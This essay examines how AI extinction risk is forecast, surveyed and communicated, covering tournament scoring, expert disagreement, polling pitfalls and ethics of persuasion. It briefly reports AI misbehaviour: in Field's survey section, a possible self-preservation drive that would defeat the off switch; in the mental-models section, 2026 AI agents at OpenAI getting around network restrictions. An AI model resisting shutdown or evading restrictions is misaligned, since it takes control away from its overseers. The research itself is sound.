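Most AI researchers have never had their predictions scored, but superforecasters have been unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance.

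The organisers wanted to know whether argument would close such gaps. Participants discussed the questions for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much.

This would be odd if both sides were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to support what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In line with this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how much long-run AI risk other participants saw.

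The tournament produced two figures and no way to choose between them, except perhaps by checking which group's other forecasts came true. Even if the discussion had produced agreement, the agreed figure might have been a poor standard, because people can converge on a mistake.

### What the resolved questions showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The organisers scored both groups' forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

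Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
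| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on every line, which could be taken as a reason to trust their 3% estimate of extinction risk over the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The climate questions weaken that inference. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and specialists did so by more. On both the AI and climate questions, then, specialists expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The climate specialists and the AI specialists were mostly different people, so this doesn't prove that the AI specialists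 were just lucky. But the four AI results all reflect the same surge in progress, so they are weak evidence that the specialists had special insight.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation.

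Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were systematically no more or less worried about extinction than the others. The accuracy score includes questions on subjects such as hydrogen prices, and one could reasonably argue that only the AI questions test judgement about AI. Too few of those have resolved to support a different conclusion yet, though more will resolve in 2030.

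Given these results, we can't call the superforecasters' low figure correct just because they are good at forecasting, or the specialists' higher figure correct just because they anticipated AI progress slightly better. The results also make it hard to defend using the public's average as the standard. For questions that resolve within a few years, the median forecast from a group of skilled forecasters is a sensible benchmark, as long as someone also compares it with the trend.

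### Where the public and the experts differ

In newer surveys, experts and the public have answered the same questions. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

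The superforecasters gave a higher estimate than the experts here, whereas in 2022 they rated extinction less likely than the experts did. The wording of the two questions suggests that the groups disagree less about whether AI will do serious damage than about how far the damage could go, though the questions were asked four years apart.

If the experts are right, the public looks too relaxed on this question but too gloomy on others. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The public also predicted slower AI progress than experts did on 71% of the Institute's forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

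The claims that the public is too frightened of AI and that it isn't frightened enough are therefore both too vague to test. A person can underestimate both how capable AI will become and the chance of a large accident, and still be more pessimistic than most experts about AI's overall effect. The Pew question also depends on values, since people who agree about the likely effects may disagree about whether those effects are good. The question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is a better basis for comparison because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. Experts told to assume that such an event happens gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031.

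### Why experts disagree

If experts disagreed only because some of them had missed an important fact, one could correct them and use the new average. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers to look for the causes of their disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe.) Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. One group expected AI to remain a tool that humans can control and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other expected advanced AI to act as an agent with its own drives, including a drive to keep running, which would make the off switch much less reliable.

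The group split almost evenly on whether a drive for self-preservation would emerge on its own in advanced AI, with 51% agreeing that it would. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that people can always turn AIs off, and academics averaged 2.93.

Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better explanations of these ideas would help.

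But familiarity may be an effect of concern rather than its cause. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, just as people who believe in astrology know more of its vocabulary. The sample can't settle this, because only 10% of those emailed replied and about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated. The survey also found that the safety researchers knew less about some standard tools of machine learning than the other respondents did.

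Different expectations about the speed of progress explain some of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, a fivefold difference. In the AI Impacts survey, the answers at the 25th and 75th percentiles were 1% and 25%, a 25-fold difference. The two surveys asked about different events, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that experts who agreed on the speed of progress would still disagree about the danger.

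Some forecasts also assume that the world will respond to the risk. A reader commenting on Hanania's article pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low figures as an argument against restrictions. Other forecasts explicitly assume no response. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the two kinds of forecast would combine estimates that answer different questions.

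### The midpoint rule

Even without an agreed probability, the Brier score shows what somebody must believe in order to call a change in public opinion an improvement. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability w for some event, and a listener's credence is p. The listener's expected score is

w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p² = (p − w)² + w(1 − w).

Lower scores are better, and only the term (p − w)² depends on the listener, so the expected score improves exactly when p moves closer to w. A campaign that raises a listener's credence from 10% to 40% moves it closer to w only if w is above the midpoint, 25%.

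Suppose three experts judge that campaign, each convinced that their own probability is the warranted one. The first says 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' figure in 2022. The second says 5%, the researchers' median in 2023. The third says 50%, the probability of human extinction that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave in an interview cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The real figures refer to somewhat different events and dates, but the three experts in this example are answering the same question.

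| Expert's probability | Expected score at 10% | Expected score at 40% | Expert's verdict on the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.013 | 0.161 | Beliefs became less accurate |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.170 | Beliefs became less accurate |
| 50% | 0.410 | 0.260 | Beliefs became more accurate |

An expert whose estimate is exactly 25% would see no difference, because both credences score 0.21. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26% of researchers gave an estimate of 25% or more. Judging by their own estimates, about three-quarters of the researchers would therefore conclude that the campaign made its audience less accurate. The minority may be right, so this doesn't prove that accuracy fell. But organisers who call the campaign educational are siding with that minority, and they should say so.

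The same rule applies to reassurance. If an AI company's advertisements lower people's credence from 10% to 1%, the change is an improvement only if the warranted probability is below the midpoint, 5.5%. The experts at 0.4% and 5% would consider the change an improvement, and the expert at 50% would not. The expert at 5% thinks the audience is now too complacent, but its credence is four points from her figure instead of five.

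Some changes in belief would count as improvements by all three experts' estimates. A drop from 70% to 55% brings the audience closer to every estimate because the midpoint, 62.5%, is above them all. A rise from 0.01% to 0.3% does the same because its midpoint, about 0.16%, is below them all. So one can say that a message improved accuracy without choosing between the three, as long as the audience started outside the range of their views and moved towards it. But the full range of expert opinion covers nearly everything, with Field citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

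The midpoint threshold is also specific to the Brier score. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes near-zero forecasts of events that happen, so it favors increases from a low starting point more than the Brier score does. For a rise from 10% to 40%, the threshold falls only slightly, from 25% to about 23%, but for a rise from 0.1% to 5%, it falls from 2.55% to about 1.3%. An expert who thinks 2% is right would therefore judge the second rise harmful under the Brier score and helpful under the logarithmic score. Anyone who uses the rule for small probabilities should choose the score before seeing the result.

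### A workable standard

Experts do not agree on a probability of extinction, so a fair test of public belief must use only questions that have answers. These can cover settled facts, the range of expert views, and the main reasons behind those views.

Settled facts include what AI systems have already done, such as reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 or compromising some of Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Test questions about these facts need precise wording. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a government restricting the initial release of an AI system, because Anthropic had already released both models. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion,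 but this total covers cybercrime of every kind, so it would be false to say that AI caused $21 billion of losses.

A survey could test whether people know the range of expert views by asking how many of every hundred AI researchers who answered the latest AI Impacts survey gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. The answer is 51. Someone who says 95 has probably heard too many warnings, and someone who says 2 too much reassurance. The question should specify the researchers who answered, because nobody knows what the rest would have said. Even insiders can find such questions hard. The tournament's most worried participants overestimated how much risk others saw.

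Understanding the reasons means being able to explain why an intelligent person might hold either view. A very worried person should be able to say why many engineers expect AI to remain a controllable tool, and an unworried person why others think an AI might resist being switched off. They don't need technical terms for this, and most of Field's experts had barely heard of some of them.

One objection to using expert opinion as the standard is that it tests what people know about experts rather than what they know about AI. Someone who knew exactly what superforecasters and specialists expected in 2022 would still have been surprised by the next three years. The standard should therefore also include settled facts, and test questions need updating as forecasts resolve.

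The standard does not measure whether someone's estimate of the probability of extinction is correct. Two people can know the same facts, describe the same range of views and explain both sides equally well, yet estimate the probability at 1% and 40%. If a campaign moves its audience from 10% to 40% without changing their scores on any of the three kinds of knowledge, the standard shows that they changed their minds without learning anything it measures, but not that they are now wrong.

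## Finding out what people already believe

The midpoint rule works only if someone knows what the audience believed beforehand. A message that leaves people with a credence of 1% in some catastrophe may have raised their credence or lowered it. Surveys are the usual way to find out what people believe, but asking a question can create the belief it is meant to measure. Most people who have never wondered whether AI could end humanity will still answer when an interviewer asks, and the wording, examples and answer options all influence the answer they give.

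### Two answers from the same graduates

Alongside its 2022 tournament for superforecasters and specialists, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up results with the Institute. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both estimates fell between the medians of the superforecasters and the specialists, which were 1% and 6% respectively for extinction from any cause.

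The Institute then gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). After that, it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

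The first figure for AI, 2%, is 600,000 times the second, 1 in 30 million. By the first figure, AI is 6,000 times as likely to wipe out humanity as lightning is to kill a given person, while by the second it is one-hundredth as likely.

Suppose the graduates' estimate is 1% after they see a message. If it was 2% before, the message lowered it, which a superforecaster at 0.38% would call an improvement and a specialist at 3% would not. If it was 1 in 30 million before, the message raised it, and only the specialist would call that an improvement.

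In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee wrote that the size of the gap had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the comparison covered only the graduates. Another commenter pointed out that because the gap was so large, even a much weaker effect could change the experts' figures substantially.

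Experts do give inconsistent answers to other questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked about future achievements in two ways: by what year an event would reach a given probability, and how probable it would be by a given year. The two versions are logically equivalent, but they produced different forecasts for every event in the survey, and the paper averaged them.

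Doctors have struggled with rare events too. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), experts on oesophageal cancer felt uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and they seemed to space the marks so that they looked attractive. They also found it hard to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands, where they worked.

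### What could explain the gap

The graduates' estimates may have drifted towards numbers they had just seen, an effect called anchoring. Someone who has just read about lightning deaths and future presidents has 300,000 and 10 million in mind. A percentage question has its own anchors, since most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99.

The format could also matter without any examples. People usually see odds used for very unlikely things, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for open contests, such as elections. Adding zeros to the X in "1 in X" is also easy, whereas writing 1 in 30 million as a percentage (0.0000033%) is awkward, so somebody who thinks extinction is practically impossible may simply answer 1%. And according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". A person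 trying to express the same faint worry in both formats would therefore choose a lower probability when answering in odds. That fits the direction of the gap, but it is extremely unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000.

Or perhaps most of the graduates had no settled number. They may have believed only that extinction from AI is "possible but very unlikely", and picked a figure that sounded like that in each format. In that case neither median is the true one. A more encouraging possibility is that the examples helped. Someone who learns how rare lightning deaths are may realise that 2% is far more than they meant, which would make the second answer the better record of their belief.

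The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate these explanations. A better experiment would assign people at random to one of six versions of the question:

| Answer format | No examples | Examples of common events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Question only | A die landing on 5: 17% | Dying from lightning: 0.0003% |
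| 1 in X | Question only | A die landing on 5: 1 in 6 | Dying from lightning: 1 in 300,000 |

The Institute's two surveys correspond to the top left and bottom right cells. If anchoring on the examples explains the gap, people who see rare events will give low answers in both formats. If the odds format explains it, people who answer "1 in X" will give low answers whatever examples they see. Commenters on the Institute's announcement proposed a similar comparison and disagreed about the likely result.

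People with no settled belief could produce either result, so the experiment needs two additions. The first is to ask the same people the same version of the question a month later and see whether their answers change. The second is to ask everyone, after they have given a number, whether AI is more or less likely to cause extinction by 2100 than a random newborn is to become US president. Someone with a real credence of 2% should easily say that extinction is more likely. If half of those who wrote 2% say the newborn becoming president is more likely, their 2% was not a credence in any useful sense.

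Until somebody runs this experiment, the safest approach is to ask one group for percentages and another for odds, and report both results. Researchers should not compare percentages from before a campaign with odds from after it.

### When "50%" means "I don't know"

In everyday English, "fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely, but it can also mean "I have no idea". If someone who has no idea writes 50% as the chance of human extinction, the survey records a gloomy forecast that the person did not make.

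Suppose that in an audience of a hundred people, sixty think the chance of some AI disaster is 2%, and forty have no idea and write 50%. The mean is 21.2%. A lecturer then gives them some facts, after which the forty say 5% and the rest still say 2%. The mean drops to 3.2% because forty people without an opinion have formed one, though it looks as if the lecturer calmed a frightened audience. The median is 2% before and after, but it can also mislead. If fifty-one people had started with no idea and written 50%, the median would have been 50%.

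Some surveys use instructions to try to stop people from writing 50% when they mean "I don't know". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is equally likely to happen or not. This may help, but a person with no idea may feel that "equally likely" describes the situation well. The instructions also explained only 0%, 50%, 100% and the ranges between them, so they don't help someone choosing between 1% and 0.01%. It would be better to offer "I don't know" as an answer and to ask anyone who writes 50% whether they mean "equally likely" or "I don't know".

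### Agreeing with the question

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, a kind of response bias called agreement bias. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both. That may be agreement bias, but it may also be good sense, because a technology can easily have both kinds of outcome.

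Contradictory statements give a clearer test of how much the way of asking affects the answers. A pollster could ask one random half of a sample whether they agree that humans will keep control of advanced AI, and the other half whether they agree that humans will lose control of it. If 60% of each half agree, the two figures add up to 120%. A consistent person could agree with only one of the statements, so, apart from sampling error, at least 20 points of that agreement come from the way of asking.

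Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Of respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. An agreeable person will say yes, and so will anyone who thinks such uses have a one-in-a-thousand chance, since "could" covers that. The alarming examples also came from the question, and a yes may refer to the weapons or only to the blackmail. Asking people how likely they think each danger is would take longer but reveal much more.

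Question wording sometimes makes little difference. In 2023 YouGov asked three versions of a question about pausing some kinds of AI development, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Support ranged only from 58% to 61%.

Differences in the answer choices that polls offer may explain some larger differences in their results. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July HarrisX poll in which 56% of voters viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. In an NBC News poll that ended in March, the figures were 26% and 46% (The Washington Times, 2026). That leaves 8% of voters with neither view in the HarrisX poll and 28% in the NBC poll. If only NBC offered a neutral answer, that could explain much of the gap, though opinion may also have changed between the polls.

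### What people say without prompting

A survey that lists dangers can suggest ones that people had forgotten or never considered. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, avoided this by asking 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI. Far more would name climate change (58%), nuclear and similar weapons (42%) or pandemics (37%). In 2023 YouGov gave people a list and let them choose up to three causes, and 17% chose AI.

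The list probably raised the figure for AI by more than these numbers show. Most people in the open study gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two, which should have lowered YouGov's percentages. Climate change did get only 38% in the YouGov poll, but AI got nearly twice the share it had in the open study. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but feel silly writing it down. Either way, communicators can expect that about nine in ten people would not bring up extinction from AI themselves.

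People can name a danger without thinking it probable. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median is more than seven times the 2% that the Forecasting Research Institute got from the graduates it surveyed. Some of the high answers may have come from people who meant "I don't know".

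Open questions can also show why people reject a claim. In 2023 AI scientists and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed and why. About 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted these people's reasons into themes, and one answer could fall under several:

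| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| AI will stay under human control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

Most of the 31% did not deny the danger, and some of those who ruled out extinction still worried about other harms from AI. The statement combined a claim about a danger with a claim about how it ranks against others, and many people objected to the ranking. A campaigner who answered these objections would at least address something people had said, but might not change anyone's mind, because the researchers warn that people do not always know their own reasons.

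### How 17, 20 and 26 became 63

On 16 September 2026 the news site Politico published a poll on whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, just after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The other 15% were presumably unsure.

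Politico added up the first three groups and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", a line Common Dreams quoted. The sum is right, and most Americans did see at least a moderate risk, including 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters.

But "could" describes these answers badly. Someone who sees a very small risk also thinks that AI could destroy humanity, so the true share who think it "could" is probably above 63%. The headline also groups people who consider extinction almost certain with people who call the risk moderate, the largest of the three groups. It doesn't show where the parties differ, either. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of both Harris and Trump voters chose "almost certain". The main difference was that 26% of Harris voters chose "significant", compared with 17% of Trump voters.

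A deeper problem is that people don't agree on how large a "moderate" risk is. Suppose three people all put the chance of extinction at 3%. One calls the risk very small because it will probably never happen. Another calls it moderate because 3% is roughly the risk he would accept in a medical operation. The third calls it significant because everyone would die. Only the last two would count towards the 63%. Of the three answers included in that figure, only "almost certain" gives much information about probability. So the poll can't show whether Americans think extinction is more likely than AI researchers do, whose latest median estimate is 10%. The reported margin of error of 2.2 points covers random sampling error but none of these problems.

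Other outlets changed the result further. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* ("Americans think AI could one day destroy humanity") dropped the words "at least", which Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* kept, and reported that 70% of Harris voters had called the risk moderate. That understates the worry of those who chose a higher level. Landymore's headline overstates the majority's worry by calling them "terrified", although a person can see a moderate risk without feeling terror. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) had made a similar overstatement, since the 61% had said only that AI could threaten civilisation.

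Of every hundred Americans, 17 think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 46 see a moderate or significant risk, and 22 see little or none.

Other polls on the same danger use different thresholds. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll from around the start of June in which 27% of American voters said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title treats this as not caring, but people can care about an issue outside their top two. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The public may have grown more worried over the summer, but it is also much easier to be somewhat concerned about something that could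 potentially happen than to call it likely.

Politico's question about policy offered two main answers. 48% said AI is good enough already and development should pause, and 31% wanted it to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four answers, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow development down. Some of Politico's 48% might well have preferred a slowdown had it been an option.

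### The mental models method

A poll can only measure the beliefs that its designers thought to ask about. *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002), by M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, describes a way to find the others. A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which they use to decide what to do about it. One of the book's cases is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Some people believed that radon contaminates a house for good, but half of it decays in about four days, so the problem goes away once no more gets in. People who think the damage is permanent may see no point in testing their homes, and telling them how many people radon kills won't change that.

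The method suits AI because people who have no settled estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction may still have firm ideas about how an AI system works and who can switch it off. It could work as follows for one danger, an AI agent that keeps acting after its operators try to stop it.

The researchers begin with an expert diagram, with arrows showing how factors influence each other. For the runaway agent, the factors would include the goals it acquired in training, the networks and passwords it can reach, how closely people watch it, and how quickly they can cut it off. They would also include competition between companies, which affects how long they spend on testing. Experts with different views then check the diagram. Experts broadly agree on how radon gets into a house, but the AI experts in Field's survey split almost evenly on whether advanced AI would develop a drive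 to preserve itself. The researchers should mark the arrow leading to that drive as disputed. Otherwise they may treat one side's opinion as a fact that the public has failed to learn.

The next step is to hold long, open interviews with members of the public. The interviewer starts with a prompt like "Tell me about AI systems getting out of control" and follows up only on what the person brings up, with questions like "You mentioned switching it off. Can you tell me more about that?" The interviewer waits until the end to ask about factors the person has left out, because mentioning them earlier would have the same effect as a pollster's list. Twenty or thirty interviews usually bring up most of the common beliefs but are too few to show how common each one is. In Rethink Priorities' American study, some people wrote that an AI can do only what humans have programmed it to do, and interviews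 would probably turn up the same idea.

A survey of a larger sample then measures how many people hold each belief. Its statements use the interviewees' own words where possible. Some are true and some are false, so that researchers can detect agreement bias, and "I don't know" is always an option. Two false statements for the runaway agent might be "An AI system can only take steps that its programmers wrote in advance" and "Once an AI agent has broken out of a test, nobody can stop it".

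The researchers compare the answers with the expert diagram to find where they differ. Suppose 55% accept the first statement and 40% the second. The first belief makes people too relaxed and the second makes them too frightened, so a message that corrected only one would push its audience in the direction its author preferred. Differences matter most when many people share the belief and when correcting it could change a decision, such as whether to let an agent use one's bank account or support a law on testing.

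The draft message covers those gaps and leaves out what people already know. For the runaway agent, it might read: "Companies train AI systems instead of writing out every step, so a system can do things its makers did not plan. In 2026, AI agents in training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions, and no person directed the individual steps. People did stop the agents. Experts disagree about how hard it would be to stop more advanced systems." A few readers then say aloud what they think each sentence means. If several of them conclude that the agents were angry with their makers, the draft needs another sentence to correct that.

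## Deciding whether to inform or to persuade

A communicator who knows what people believe can use that knowledge to fill gaps in their understanding so that they can judge the danger for themselves, or to find the quickest way to bring them to her own conclusion. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* that these aims often conflict. A writer who wants to persuade as many readers as possible will play down or leave out whatever counts against the conclusion.

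### From numbers to partnership

Experts on industrial hazards faced this choice long before AI researchers did. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) reviews twenty years of their attempts to talk to the public and sorts them into stages. At each stage, the experts hoped that one more step would be enough.

Risk experts began by getting the numbers right and keeping them to themselves. When their silence made people suspicious, they published the numbers, and when few people understood them, they explained what they meant. Then they tried comparing the risks with familiar ones. A company would argue that people had no reason to object to its plant because it was no riskier than something they did every day. Fischhoff replies that people accept risks for the benefits that come with them, and can sensibly refuse even a small risk that brings them no benefit. A guide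 for managers of chemical plants printed its comparison tables with a warning, in capitals, that using them could severely damage the manager's credibility.

Later the experts described the benefits as well as the risks, and learned to treat people with respect. In the last stage they brought in members of the public as partners, who contributed what they knew and joined early enough to affect the decision. The earlier steps are still necessary, because partners need the right numbers.

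Fischhoff calls this history speculative because nobody had documented the field systematically. It is an experienced researcher's account and doesn't prove that partnership works. Fischhoff hopes for "fewer, but better conflicts" and accepts that people who understand a project may still reject it, which a persuader would count as a failure.

### Schneider's dilemma

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the tension between informing and persuading in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that he and his colleagues had to include every doubt and caveat as scientists, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of a climate disaster, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make "little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could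 solve. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

Critics usually leave that sentence out. For example, in *Resources and Population* (1996), published in a physicists' newsletter, the economist Julian Simon ends the quotation at "being honest" and adds that he knows of no evidence that false warnings of doom do good on balance. The printed version also included a sentence about scientists "stretching the truth" that Schneider had never said. Simon reported this error to the editor after publication. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had been complaining about media that leave no time for either the caveats or the full range of threats.

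The missing sentence shows that Schneider did not recommend dishonesty, but it doesn't explain how to be both honest and effective. In his reply, he suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and publishing at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them.

Schneider's own words were quoted without their caveat, which is a good argument for the first remedy. People who quote a warning can easily drop a caveat in a separate sentence. It is harder to drop the uncertainty from "a quarter of the researchers surveyed said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more", because it is part of the claim. Schneider also urged scientists to warn audiences that "what to do" is a value choice, while "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions.

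### Five rules for informing

In 2020 Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues published five rules for people who want to inform. They worked with the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication in Cambridge.

The first rule, "inform, not persuade", governs the other four. The communicator tries to help readers choose without pushing them towards any option, and succeeds if they understand the evidence, whatever they decide.

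The second is to offer balance without false balance. A fair account of the risk of losing control of AI covers the costs and benefits of each response and the reasons many engineers expect AI to remain controllable. It does not give equal space to a claim with hardly any evidence.

The third and fourth rules, to disclose uncertainties and to state the quality of the evidence, are easy to confuse. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the wide spread of answers shows uncertainty, while the low response rate and the lack of past extinctions to learn from lower the quality of the evidence. The evidence would have been poor even if every researcher had answered 10%.

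The last rule is to "inoculate against misinformation", which means correcting a false claim before readers meet it.

Following the rules is meant to make a communicator trustworthy, whether or not people trust her. Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, quote Spiegelhalter on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that people must be able to find, understand, use and check information. Spiegelhalter says most people will never check, but those who know the subject should be able to. That possibility makes filtering evidence riskier for the communicator. *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* turns the rules into a tool for assessing scientific papers that make policy recommendations.

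### Does balance cost trust?

Many communicators fear that people will trust them less if they admit doubts. Kerr and colleagues tested this in two experiments with British adults. In April 2021, 1,959 people under 50 who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine read one of two messages. The persuasive message, a shortened National Health Service page, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and encouraged people to get vaccinated. The balanced message presented vaccination as the reader's choice, gave trial results and the frequency of side effects, said that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and explained that the vaccines do not alter DNA. In the second experiment, 1,034 people read either the government's arguments for a new nuclear power plant or a balanced version of similar length. Readers then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

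| Topic | What readers rated | Persuasive message | Balanced message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | The information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Vaccines | Its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power | The information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power | Its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences for vaccines could easily be due to chance. The differences for nuclear power probably aren't, but they are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

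Trust also depended on what readers already believed. In both experiments, people who were sceptical about vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one. The most enthusiastic 14% in the vaccine experiment trusted the persuasive message slightly more. If the pattern holds for AI, a balanced warning would gain trust mainly among people who think the danger is exaggerated, and a balanced reassurance mainly among people who are frightened. But the persuasive messages argued in favour of vaccines and nuclear power, so the experiments don't show how people react to one-sided warnings.

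Readers of the persuasive message about nuclear power trusted it less than others trusted the balanced message, yet they supported the new plant more. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so the persuasive message may have raised it or the balanced one may have lowered it. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ between readers of persuasive and balanced messages.

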